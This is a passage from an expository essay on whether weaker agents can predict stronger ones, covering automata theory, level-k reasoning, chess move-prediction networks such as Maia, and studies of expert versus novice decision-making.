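An exponentially larger automaton can win almost every round even without this knowledge. Ben-Porath's version works through a list of all possible opponents, playing the best reply to the current candidate and moving to the next whenever it loses. In matching pennies, this requires n^(2n+2) · 2^n states, or about 10^25 for an opponent with ten states. Makarov's *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) reduces the requirement to 2^n times a polynomial and proves that roughly 2^n states are necessary. It uses fewer states because the winner has to model only how its opponent behaves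 while losing. There are about 10^24 different ten-state automata for this game, but at most 20,480 ten-state patterns of losing behaviour. A predictor can therefore do very well with a model much smaller than a full description of the agent.

One might expect a sudden jump when the larger automaton reaches 2^n states. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, proved that there is none. A player with about 1.999^n states already does nearly as well as one who sees each move in advance. They left open what happens at intermediate sizes when the smaller automaton can react to its opponent. For a smaller automaton that ignores its opponent, like the random loop, Neyman (2006), in *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, gives a formula for the whole range. If the larger automaton has m states and θ = log2(m)/n, the formula for matching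 pennies reduces to

1 − H(a) = θ, where H(a) = −a · log2(a) − (1 − a) · log2(1 − a)

and a is the share of rounds that the larger automaton wins. The formula is exact only in the limit, but it gives a rough picture for an opponent with 1,000 states.

| θ | States in the larger automaton | Share of rounds it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 million | 58% |
| 0.10 | 10^30 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 10^75 | 79% |
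| 0.50 | 10^150 | 89% |
| 1.00 | 10^301 | nearly 100% |

The success rate rises very slowly as the memory gap grows. A memory a thousand times larger than the opponent's raises it from 50 to about 58 per cent. Success also depends on the length of the match. According to Neyman, a player with unlimited memory can predict an n-state opponent once the match lasts much longer than n log n rounds, and he conjectured that much shorter matches are not enough.

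These results are about a stronger player predicting a weaker one, whereas Vinge's principle is about a weaker player predicting a stronger one. Neyman's 1997 chapter covers that case too. He proved that an automaton with n states can play a fixed, non-random sequence against which an automaton with m states does no better in the limit than against coin flips, provided that m · log(m)/n goes to zero. It is enough for n to be the square of m. A moderate advantage in memory can therefore make an agent unpredictable to a weaker one, while predicting a weaker agent that randomises takes an exponential advantage. However, Neyman's theorem only establishes that such a sequence exists, and an automaton with another goal, such as winning at chess, has no reason to play it.

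### Reasoning one step further

In other models, a very small edge is enough to defeat a predictor completely. Economists use level-k models to describe players who think a fixed number of steps ahead. A level-0 player does not reason about the others. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and makes the best reply, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

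In the game "guess two thirds of the average", each member of a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the group's average wins. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50, and players at each higher level pick two thirds of the level below's average.

| Level | Average the player expects | Player's own guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | random, averaging 50 |
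| 1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |

A level-1 player expects the group's average to be 50, but the average is 22.2 in a group of level-2 players and 14.8 in a group of level-3 players. The error therefore grows gradually, from 27.8 to 35.2 points, and levels off below 50 however many steps of reasoning the others add. Scoring the forecast only as right or wrong produces a threshold instead, because the forecast fails as soon as the others reason one step further and additional steps cannot make the score any worse.

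The misprediction comes from a false belief about how the others think, though, and not really from a lack of ability. A level-1 player who knew that the others were at level 2 could easily multiply by two thirds once more. The better reasoner can hold a false belief too: a level-3 player among level-1 players expects 22.2 and sees 33.3.

With only two options, a larger gap can even make an agent easier to predict. Suppose a level-0 evader in matching pennies always shows heads. The level-1 matcher plays heads, so the level-2 evader shows tails and beats it every round. The level-3 matcher then plays tails, and the level-4 evader goes back to heads. The level-1 matcher still expects heads, so it predicts the level-4 evader perfectly despite being three levels below it. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence fails here.

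In *Diagonalization*, Habryka (2025) used rock-paper-scissors to show that two players cannot both predict and counter each other. If Alice predicts that Bob will play rock, she plays paper. But if Bob correctly predicts her paper, he plays scissors, so Alice's prediction was wrong. Habryka pictured the successful predictor as a larger agent that contains the smaller one. A reader objected that an agent that defeats a prediction is not necessarily the larger one, since someone might have told it the prediction.

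### An agent that does the opposite

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes such an agent, a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other. The box will prove the prediction wrong however much time, computing power and information about the past the predictor has. The capability gap is enormous and entirely in the predictor's favour. The predictor fails only because it has to reveal its forecast to the box, and it could predict the box correctly if it kept the forecast hidden. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) concludes that the puzzle shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove their own prediction.

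Scriven's contrarian is more capable than the box because it works out the secret forecast for itself. It wants above all to prove the predictor wrong. It knows all the information the predictor is using and can calculate what follows from that information before it must choose. If the information implied that it would choose a particular option, the contrarian would discover this and choose another. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction at all.

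In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the contrarian can both have enough computing power to finish their calculations. They saw no reason to believe this. The predictor has to calculate what the contrarian will do, including the contrarian's own calculations, and the contrarian has to calculate what the predictor will conclude. For any given contrarian, some predictor could do enough calculation to succeed, and for any given predictor, some contrarian could do enough to escape. If only the predictor finishes, its forecast is right. If the predictor can't finish, it has to guess, and the contrarian may be guessing too.

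On this account, whether prediction succeeds depends on how much each side can compute relative to the other, so a modest advantage near the boundary could reverse the result. But this applies only to an agent whose main aim is to avoid being predicted. A chess program is built to win, so it will play the obvious move if that move is best.

### Tic-tac-toe and the fixed list of actions

Tic-tac-toe is at the other extreme, simple enough for people to play perfectly. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a person who plays perfectly can predict a draw against any perfect opponent, however intelligent.

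The opponent's moves are slightly less certain. If the person opens in the centre, the only safe replies are the corners, because a reply on any edge square loses to correct play. The person can be sure that an opponent playing safely will take a corner, but the board's symmetry makes all four equally good. If the opponent picks among them at random, even the best forecast has a penalty of 2 bits.

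The person can be this confident because the rules list every possible move. Similarly, the next symbol in Legg's setting is always 0 or 1, Ben-Porath's automata choose from a fixed set of actions, and Scriven's contrarian picks one of n alternatives. In each case, someone who understands nothing about the agent can still guess correctly one time in n on average, and a player can work out in advance how much protection a coin toss gives.

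These guarantees fail if the list of actions is incomplete. Suppose the evader in matching pennies discovers that the rules allow a coin to stand on its edge, and that an edge beats both heads and tails. A matcher who tosses a fair coin gives this move no probability and now loses every round. The evader has become cognitively uncontainable for the matcher, and no theorem about a fixed list of actions can show how large a capability gap must be before that happens.

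## Chess records: how well models of weaker players predict stronger ones

The chess site Lichess has published billions of games along with the players' ratings. These records can be used to measure how well real moves can be predicted across a known capability gap. They do not include weak players' guesses about a master's next move, but researchers have trained neural networks to imitate players of a given strength, and a network that imitates weak players can stand in for a weak predictor.

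### How Maia works

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, the best known of these imitators, as a set of nine networks. Each network was trained on 12 million games between players in the same 100-point rating band, with bands running from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. At the time, the average Lichess rating was 1525, and about a tenth of players were rated above 2000.

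Maia adapts the design of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, to predict the moves people play instead of finding the moves that win. Each of Maia's networks takes a position and the six previous moves by each side, and assigns a probability to every move. The most likely move is its first guess. Strong chess programs also search, which means trying out lines of play several moves deep. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left search out of Maia because it made the predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

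The test used 10,000 other games from each band. It excluded the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and any move by a player with under 30 seconds left, leaving about 500,000 positions per band. Every network was most accurate on players near its own level, usually one band higher. The 1100 network's accuracy peaked at 50.8 per cent, on players in the 1200s, and the 1900 network's at 52.9 per cent, on players in the 1900s.

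These peaks are the main reason to treat each network as an estimate of what a player at that level would do. CSSLab, the University of Toronto group behind Maia, points out that there would have been no 1100-level style to learn if weak players made the same moves as strong ones apart from random blunders. In fact, Maia predicted the exact move more than a quarter of the time even when a player made a gross blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured.

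Using the 1100 network to predict a master's move means predicting what an 1100-rated player would do in the same position. This is close to what Audere called projecting.

### Accuracy across the rating gap

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) tested the original networks and Maia-2 on three groups of players. Maia-2 is a single network that takes both players' ratings as input and adjusts its predictions to them. The table shows move-matching accuracy.

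| Players whose moves are predicted | 1100 network | 1500 network | 1900 network | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 51.5% | 50.8% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 49.1% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| Above 2000 | 45.9% | 50.8% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

The 1100 network loses 2.4 points from the first group to the second and another 3.3 from the second to the third. The decline is gradual, without the sharp drop that the all-or-nothing reading implies.

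Expected scores change much faster over the same gaps. By the Elo formula, an 1100-rated player should score 50 per cent against an equal, just under 2 per cent against someone rated 1800, and about 0.6 per cent against someone rated 2000. These figures are approximate because Lichess uses a descendant of the Elo system. The expected score falls by a factor of almost 90, while the share of moves that the 1100 network predicts falls by about a ninth. An observer at the 1100 level can therefore go from having no idea who will win to being more than 99 per cent sure, while losing only a little accuracy on the moves. Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for this combination of less confidence about the moves and more confidence about the result.

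Predicting weaker players is also difficult. On players below 1600, the 1900 network is 3 points less accurate than the 1100 network. On players above 2000, the 1100 network is about 7 points less accurate than the 1900 network. The second gap is more than twice as large, but the two aren't directly comparable because the rating differences are unequal. Everyone in the top group is at least 800 rating points above the 1100 network's band, while many players in the bottom group are only 300 or 400 below the 1900 network's.

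The 2020 tests allow a fairer comparison, across an 800-point rating gap in both directions. The lowest score for any Maia network on any of the nine rating bands was 46 per cent, when the 1900 network predicted 1100-rated players. The 1100 network therefore scored at least 46 per cent on 1900-rated players. The 1900 network's low score may be partly because weak players are less consistent, which makes them harder for anyone to predict. These figures are not good evidence that stronger players are harder to predict than equally distant weaker ones.

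Being much better at chess doesn't make a program good at predicting people either. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, picks its moves mainly by searching. With its search limited to a depth of 15, it matched 36.9 per cent of moves by players rated below 1600 and 44.6 per cent by players rated above 2000. The 1100 network did better on both groups. Stockfish was choosing the move it rated best rather than predicting a person's choice, so skill at a game is partly separate from skill at predicting its players.

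### The same gap in bits

Tang and colleagues also reported perplexity, on a different set of positions. Its base-2 logarithm is the cross-entropy in bits.

| Players whose moves are predicted | 1100 network: perplexity | 1100 network: bits | 1900 network: perplexity | 1900 network: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 5.05 | 2.34 | 4.44 | 2.15 |
| 1600 to 2000 | 5.56 | 2.48 | 4.71 | 2.24 |
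| Above 2000 | 6.01 | 2.59 | 4.86 | 2.28 |

The 1100 network's penalty rises by 0.25 bits from the weakest group of players to the strongest, which is equivalent to choosing among six equally likely moves instead of five. Guessing at random among 30 legal moves would give a penalty of 4.9 bits, so the network keeps most of its advantage over random guessing even when it predicts players who would beat an 1100-rated opponent almost every time.

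The 1900 network has the lower penalty for every group, even the weakest, although the 1100 network's first guesses were more accurate for that group in the other test. The 1100 network may assign probabilities less accurately regardless of who is playing. Comparing the two networks on the same moves cancels out the players' own randomness, and the 1100 network's extra penalty is then 0.19 bits for the weakest group, 0.24 for the middle group and 0.31 for the strongest. If the 0.19 bits reflect a general flaw in the network, the larger capability gap accounts for only about 0.12 of the strongest group's 0.31 bits.

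### Agreement with superhuman programs

The gaps between people are small compared with the gap between a club player and a top chess program. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how often pairs of programs chose the same move across all their test positions. The programs included several versions of Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, ranging from an early one that played nearly at random to a very strong one.

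| | 1100 network | 1900 network | Strongest Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 network | 65% | | |
| Strongest Leela | 57% | 63% | |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 42% | 46% | 47% |
| Weakest Leela | 32% | 28% | 28% |

The 1100 network matched 46 per cent of moves by players rated above 2000 and 42 per cent of Stockfish's. That is a small decline for such a large increase in strength, though the two figures come from different sets of positions.

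The Leela results are more surprising, because the 1100 network matched the strongest version more often than it matched people at its own level. Leela also became easier to predict as it improved, with the network's match rate rising from 32 per cent for the weakest version through 39, 48 and 54 to 57 per cent for the strongest. There are fewer good moves than bad ones, and the good ones often have reasons that a weak player can see. Maia also uses a version of Leela's network design, which may give the two programs shared tendencies and inflate their agreement.

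Stockfish agreed with the strongest Leela on 47 per cent of moves and with the 1900 network on 46 per cent. Weak play therefore can't explain most of the mismatch between a club-level network and Stockfish, since a far stronger program disagrees with Stockfish nearly as often. Many positions probably have several good moves, and the programs choose differently among them. Agreement is also only a rough measure of predictability, because none of these programs was designed to predict another. A network trained on Stockfish's games would probably match its moves more often.

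The 65 per cent agreement between the 1100 and 1900 networks probably understates how similar players at those levels are. Networks only 200 points apart agreed on at most 79 per cent of moves, and some of that disagreement comes from training each network separately. Maia-2 avoids this problem because it is a single network. Tang and colleagues gave it the same positions with different ratings for the player, and its first guess changed in at most 22 per cent of them. The most likely move for a beginner was usually also the most likely for a master, which explains much of the slow decline in accuracy.

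### Newer models and the strongest players

Accuracy has improved since the first Maia. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which uses the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Its largest version predicted 57.1 per cent of moves on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes per game. On the same positions, Maia-2 predicted 52.0 per cent, and the original Maia network closest to the player's rating predicted 51.6 per cent. ALLIE, introduced in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), reached 55.7 per cent by treating a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text.

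Maia-3 was trained on games by players at every level and takes their ratings as an input, so its results show how predictable players are to a model trained on their peers' games, rather than to a model of weaker players like the 1100 network. *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) tested Maia-3 on 4.8 million blitz positions, one from each game, excluding accounts registered as bots. The table compares the smallest version of Maia-3 (5 million parameters) with the largest (79 million).

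| Player's blitz rating | Smallest Maia-3 | Largest Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1000 | 50.6% | 51.4% |
| 1400 to 1500 | 54.8% | 56.0% |
| 1800 to 1900 | 57.0% | 58.5% |
| 2000 to 2100 | 58.0% | 59.9% |
| Above 2200 | 59.2% | 61.9% |

This predictor is more accurate on stronger players. Monroe and colleagues explain the trend by dividing the error into randomness in the players' choices and a shortfall in the model, which correspond to entropy and KL divergence. Weak players choose inconsistently, and a better model gains little on them because their play is unsophisticated. Strong players are more consistent, but a model needs more ability to work out the reasons for their moves. Johnson's figures fit this account, because the larger network gains less than one point on the weakest players and 2.7 points on the strongest.

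The rows in this table can't be matched with those in the Maia-2 table, which groups players by their ratings in slower "rapid" games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports that a player rated 1800 in rapid on Lichess is significantly weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz. The trend within each table is more reliable than any comparison between the tables.

A drop in accuracy at high ratings may also be a fault of the predictor rather than a sign that stronger players are less predictable. On Johnson's positions, Maia-2's accuracy peaked at 54.4 per cent for players rated in the 1900s and slipped to 53.7 per cent above 2200. But Maia-2 puts everyone above 2000 into one category, and Maia-3's accuracy keeps rising through the same range.

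Monroe and colleagues found a similar drop in Maia-3's accuracy at higher ratings, above 2600, but left open whether the best players are really harder to predict. Carlson (2026) examined this range in *Matilda* after removing chess programs and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. These made up at least three quarters of the original positions from players above 3000, which casts doubt on any unfiltered figure for elite players. Among the remaining human players, the medium-sized Maia-3 predicted 62.9 per cent of moves at 2700 to 2800, 59.8 per cent at 2900 to 3000, and 61.1 per cent above 3000.

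Carlson then added a second network that could adjust Maia-3's probabilities. It received Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked as most likely, along with a short numerical summary of the individual player's style. For players above 3000, accuracy rose from 61.1 to 68.4 per cent. Comparisons with and without the evaluations showed that most of this gain came from Stockfish. The gain was largest in positions where Maia-3's first choice had a tactical flaw that the player avoided. Some elite moves that had looked random were therefore the result of calculation that Maia-3 could not reproduce.

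Below 2800, accuracy rose by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, but in that range the second network had Stockfish's evaluations only for the slower games, so it is unclear at what rating calculation starts to matter. Zhang and colleagues found that adding search to ALLIE improved its predictions for players rated about 2300 or higher.

Search made the original Maia worse at predicting players rated between 1100 and 1900, but it makes newer models better at predicting elite players. Calculating therefore seems to help a predictor only when the players themselves calculate well. This supports the graded reading and suggests that a predictor can make up part of a shortfall in ability with a machine's help.

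### Whole lines of play

A club player who wants to foresee a grandmaster's plan has to predict several moves in a row. Suppose each guess is right or wrong independently of the others. The 1900 network matches 53 per cent of moves by players above 2000, so its chance of getting eight in a row is

0.53^8 ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6 per cent

The 1100 network matches 46 per cent, which gives

0.46^8 ≈ 0.002, or about 0.2 per cent

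A predictor close to the players' own level would foresee such an eight-move line about once in 160 attempts, and a much weaker one about once in 500. A difference of 7 percentage points per move thus becomes a threefold difference over eight moves, and would become about seventeenfold over twenty. However, both predictors almost always fail. Another grandmaster would also almost always fail to foresee a grandmaster's next eight moves, so a person's failure to do so is weak evidence of a large capability gap.

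Assuming independence probably makes these chances too low. Predictable moves tend to come together, as when two players capture and recapture on the same square. In an extreme case, half of all eight-move lines might be forced exchanges, in which a predictor gets 80 per cent of moves right, and the other half open struggles, in which it gets 26 per cent right. Its average accuracy is still 53 per cent, but its chance of predicting a whole line rises to about 8 per cent.

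A predictor can do much better by listing several possibilities for each move. Johnson's own model, ChessMimic, has a separate network for each of 14 rating bands. Across all levels, its first guess was right 56 per cent of the time, and the move played was among its top three guesses 83 per cent of the time and its top five 91 per cent of the time. If its success on each move were independent of the others here too, its five-move shortlists would include all eight moves in about 48 per cent of lines. But five options at each of eight moves make 390,625 possible lines, far too many for a person to prepare for.

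Carlson found that even for players rated above 3000, the move played was among Maia-3's top 16 predictions in 99.7 per cent of positions. This is a loose test, because 16 moves are about half of those available in a typical position, but it suggests that moves missing from the predictor's list of candidates are rare in chess. Most of the difficulty is in predicting which move on the list the player will choose.

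### What a match rate can hide

These predictors differ from people in ways that affect the results in both directions. A Maia network draws on millions of games, and its first guess is the move it rates most common at that level. A single player is a less reliable guide. Suppose that players at a certain level choose move A 70 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 10 per cent. A network that always guesses A is right 70 per cent of the time. A person at that level who guesses whatever they would play themselves will match a peer only 54 per cent of the time, because

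0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

A person who knows the opponent is a master can look for something better than the first move that comes to mind, whereas the 1100 network gives the same forecast whoever is playing. Asking people to guess the master's moves, as grandmasters have done with AlphaZero's, would be more informative.

Easy moves also raise every predictor's score, though predicting them is little evidence that the predictor understands the player. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that accuracy rose with the gap in quality between the best move and the second best, which was often large because the best move was an obvious recapture. ALLIE correctly predicted 87 per cent of pawn promotions, in which a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes a stronger piece.

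Obvious moves can also hide part of the effect of a capability gap. Suppose that 30 per cent of moves by players above 2000 are so obvious that the 1100 and 1900 networks each predict 95 per cent of them. To reach their overall scores of 45.9 and 53.2 per cent, the networks would have to predict about 25 and 35 per cent of the remaining moves. The 1100 network would then predict nearly 30 per cent fewer of those moves than the 1900 network, compared with 14 per cent fewer overall. The 30 and 95 per cent figures in the assumption are invented, but obvious moves almost certainly reduce the measured difference to some extent.

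Positions with several equally good moves, by contrast, can lower the match rate and exaggerate how badly a predictor has misunderstood a player. A predictor who expects one sound developing move and sees another scores zero for that position, although the choice between them may make no difference to the game.

The largest problem is that a match rate counts every miss equally, even though a few of them may decide the game. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having versions of ALLIE play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. One version chose its moves according to the probabilities it gave to human moves, with its rating input set to the opponent's level. It was roughly even with players below 2100, but scored only 11.1 per cent against players above 2400, which by the Elo formula puts it about 360 points below them. Picking moves partly at random explains only part of this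 weakness. Another version always played the move it gave the highest probability for a player rated 2500, and it still lost three quarters of its games against opponents above 2400.

Zhang and colleagues then added search to the first version, which searched more in positions where a person would think for longer. Against opponents rated about 2500, its performance rating rose from 2136 to 2528. Its accuracy at predicting human moves, averaged over all levels, rose from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent. The gain in accuracy was larger than average for expert players, but still small compared with the improvement of nearly 400 rating points.

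Opponents of the version of ALLIE without search noticed the kind of move it got wrong. One player, rated 2038, described winning twice after it gave away a piece for no apparent reason.

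## Laboratory studies of what novices miss when experts act

Chess records show how often a model of weaker players fails to predict a stronger player's move, but not why a person would fail to predict it. A novice may never think of the expert's move, or may think of it and rate it too low. Psychologists have found evidence of both failures in physics, board games and sport. In most of their experiments, experts and novices say what they would do themselves. These answers are relevant to prediction because a novice with no better method will start from their own choice when predicting an expert's. In a smaller group of experiments, people predict what an opponent will do.

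### How experts and novices sort problems

People have to decide what kind of situation they are in before they can think of ways to respond. Psychologists use the term "problem representation" for how a person sorts and describes a situation to themselves. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) compared the representations of eight physics PhD students with those of eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person sorted 24 textbook problems into groups with similar solutions, without solving them.

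Both groups made between eight and nine categories on average, but they shared only 5 of the 20 distinct categories. The undergraduates sorted mostly by the objects and terms in the text. All eight grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two about blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students sorted mostly by the law of physics that would solve the problem. Six of them paired two problems with no obvious resemblance because conservation of energy solves both. The PhD students also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, perhaps because a governing law is harder to find than an object named in the text.

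Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems that deliberately mixed objects and laws. In one pair, a man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. In one version, the solver must find the tension in the rope, which calls for Newton's second law. In the other, the solver must find how fast the man hits the ground, which is easier with conservation of energy. A novice put both versions in a group he described as always having a block hanging down, while a physics professor separated them. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted partly by law, but split the force problems into separate groups for pulleys, springs and inclined planes. He was the only person tested at that stage, but his mixed sorting is what we would expect if representations change gradually with training.

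Later results have been less clear-cut. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, report that attempts to replicate the study often fail because the result depends heavily on which problems the experimenter picks. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, had three introductory classes sort problems, including some from the original study, and got contrasting results. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts relied mainly on underlying principles but did worse when problems looked alike on the surface, and that some novices could use principles too. The difference between experts and novices is probably real, but it is a matter of degree, and novices do not misread every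 problem.

### A block dropped on a spring

Chi and colleagues asked two physicists who had often taught mechanics, and two novices with an A in the subject, to think aloud about how they would approach each of 20 problems. In one problem, a block of mass M falls from a height X onto a spring, and the task is to find the spring's greatest compression.

One physicist began to consider conservation of energy on reading that the block falls from a height. She then looked for a clear "before" and "after", and found them in the release of the block and the moment of greatest compression. She also checked that friction would not drain any energy away. If K is the stiffness of the spring, d is its greatest compression and X is the height above the top of the spring, her approach leads to

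Mg(X + d) = ½Kd²

The left side is the energy the block loses by falling, and the right side is the energy stored in the spring.

One of the novices thought of two formulas, one for each object. Gravity pulls on the block with a force of Mg, and a spring pushes back with a force of Kd. Both formulas contain a force, so the novice set them equal:

Mg = Kd

If a block with a mass of 1 kilogram falls 1 metre onto a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, and g is taken as 10, the novice's equation gives a compression of 5 centimetres and the physicist's gives 37. The two forces balance at 5 centimetres, but the block is moving fastest at that point and compresses the spring another 32 centimetres before it stops. The novice's equation doesn't contain the height X, so it would give the same answer for a fall of 100 metres.

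If this novice had to predict the physicist's first step, they would probably guess a formula for one of the forces. Comparing the two force formulas would not help, because the physicist starts with conservation of energy, which the novice did not consider. The novice had almost certainly encountered that law during the course but did not connect it to this situation.

Another part of the study supports this explanation. When two experts and two novices spent three minutes describing problems about inclined planes, the experts attached conditions to their methods. One said, in effect, to use conservation of energy if the plane is smooth. A novice mentioned the same law, but only as something a problem might involve, not as a method to apply. Eight experts and eight novices also circled the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was, and the novices circled nearly all the words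 the experts did. Novices seem to notice the right words without drawing the same conclusions from them.

### The first option that comes to mind

In chess, this kind of recognition can happen within seconds. Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, count Adriaan de Groot's 1946 work among the earliest systematic research on how players solve problems. De Groot had players think aloud while choosing a move. World-class players found the promising moves much sooner than weaker players, though they did not consider many more moves. After five seconds, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Later research has found that stronger players do look further ahead. De Groot's weaker players were still experts, which may partly explain why he found little difference in how much players searched.

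Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, concluded that skilled players tend to think of their strongest move first. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) tested this on 34 players in three groups, rated below 2000, from 2000 to 2399, and 2400 or higher. For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to write down a move, another 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four more minutes to make a final choice. Two grandmasters, with help from Stockfish, graded every move from 1 for a blunder to 5 for the best move available.

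The average grade was 3.75 for the top group, 3.26 for the middle group and 2.60 for the lowest. The first candidate was reliably better than the next two only in the top group. Extra time improved the choices of the two weaker groups but made no difference to the masters. The masters also listed slightly more moves, 3.6 against 2.8 in the lowest group, though with so few players this could be chance. The experimenters chose positions that allow several reasonable ideas, and the players came up with about eight different first moves in each. In such positions, a master's first idea will often differ from another strong player's as well as from a weaker player's.

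The best known explanation for good first ideas comes from research on handball. In *Take The First* (2003), the psychologists Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab proposed that a familiar situation brings the most strongly associated action to mind first, then weaker associations. Longer lists of options would then contain more poor ones, so a player does well to take the first. *Advancing theory and application of cognitive research in sport* (Belling, Suss and Ward, 2014) describes the experiment behind this rule. Eighty-five players of intermediate skill watched 31 clips that froze at a moment of decision. For each clip, they named the first action that came to mind for the player with the ball, then any others, and then chose the best.

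The players usually named two or three actions, and a panel of experts rated the first more highly than the later ones. The more options players named, the worse their final choices tended to be. Raab and Johnson (2007), in *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, then compared 69 experts, near-experts and non-experts. The experts had better first ideas and made better final choices, but their lists were about as long as everyone else's. A novice's list can therefore be as long as an expert's and still lack the action the expert takes. However, a panel's ratings measure agreement with expert opinion, and nobody knows whether the preferred pass or shot would have worked.

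### Overlooking less and looking further ahead

A novice who thinks of the right move may still not see where it leads. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied this with a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows by nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions, so nobody can play it from memory, but it is simple enough for a computer model to imitate how people choose their moves.

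The model scores a position by counting patterns of pieces. It searches ahead along the most promising lines, discards moves that initially look poor, and sometimes misses a pattern. When fitted to each player, it predicted 41 per cent of the moves that 40 people made against one another. It also partly predicted how long they thought and where they looked on the board.

Thirty people then played against computer opponents over five sessions, and their Elo ratings rose by about 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that 46 of those points came from overlooking fewer patterns and 36 from planning about one move further ahead. Players also became slightly worse at judging the value of each pattern, which lowered their ratings by about 7 points. Both kinds of improvement therefore contribute even to a modest gap, since a 90-point advantage gives the stronger player an expected score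 of only about 63 per cent.

Suppose an expert places a piece that makes both three in a row and three on a diagonal, and the opponent can block only one. A novice who overlooks the diagonal will see an ordinary threat that is easy to block. Another might notice both lines now but have had no idea, two moves earlier, why the expert was placing pieces on those squares.

If the model is right, failing to think of a move and rating it too low are often the same mistake. When the model misses a pattern, it gives a low initial score to the move that depends on that pattern. It then discards low-scoring moves without examining them further, so a quick underestimate can keep a move from being seriously considered even in a game where every legal move is visible.

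These estimates depend on the model, which puts planning depth at four to six moves. That is more than players report, partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. A version that stops sooner gives lower figures, but depth still increases with practice. Records from 1,000 users of a mobile app, each with at least 100 games, show the same two improvements. The app users also became better at judging the value of patterns, but they had started out worse at it than the laboratory players.

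More thinking time did not have the same effect as practice. When the experimenters raised the limit from 5 to 20 seconds per move, another group of 30 people planned further ahead but played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit.

### Predicting an opponent's next action

Direct tests of prediction often use a film that stops before the action is complete. Belling and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment in which Jones and Miles showed tennis players a serve and asked where the ball would land. The film stopped before, near or after the moment the racket hit the ball. Experts were more accurate than novices, especially when the film stopped before or near contact. Once the ball is in flight, a novice can use its path and relies less on reading the server's movements.

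Belling and colleagues also describe a 1989 study in which Klein and Peio asked chess players to list the moves an opponent might make and then predict the actual one. Skilled players were more accurate than less skilled players and more often listed the actual move first. Their lists were, if anything, shorter.

In *Informational Constraints, Option Generation, and Anticipation*, Murphy, Jackson and Williams give the most detailed account of what novices leave out. They showed 12 expert and 14 novice tennis players 14 rallies from professional matches, each cut off as the opponent hit the ball. Participants marked every place they thought the ball might land and rated how likely each was. A prediction was correct if the mark they rated most likely was in the same quarter of the court as the actual bounce. Two coaches had separately marked the areas a player ought to worry about, and any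 participant's mark inside one of those areas counted as relevant.

Everyone saw each rally twice, once as ordinary video and once as an animation that replaced the players with coloured cylinders. The animation kept the players' positions and the order of the shots but showed no bodies or rackets.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, video | 68% | 39% |
| Correct predictions, animation | 50% | 38% |
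| Relevant options per rally, video | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Relevant options per rally, animation | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| Irrelevant options per rally, video | 0.71 | 1.15 |
| Irrelevant options per rally, animation | 0.60 | 1.15 |

The novices did little better than someone who always guessed the most common quarter of the court. Ten of the 14 balls landed deep, so at least five must have landed in the same deep quarter, and guessing that quarter every time would have been right in at least 36 per cent of rallies. Adding the opponent's body to the picture raised the experts' accuracy by 18 percentage points and barely changed the novices'. In V-information terms, the opponent's posture held usable information for the experts and almost none for the novices.

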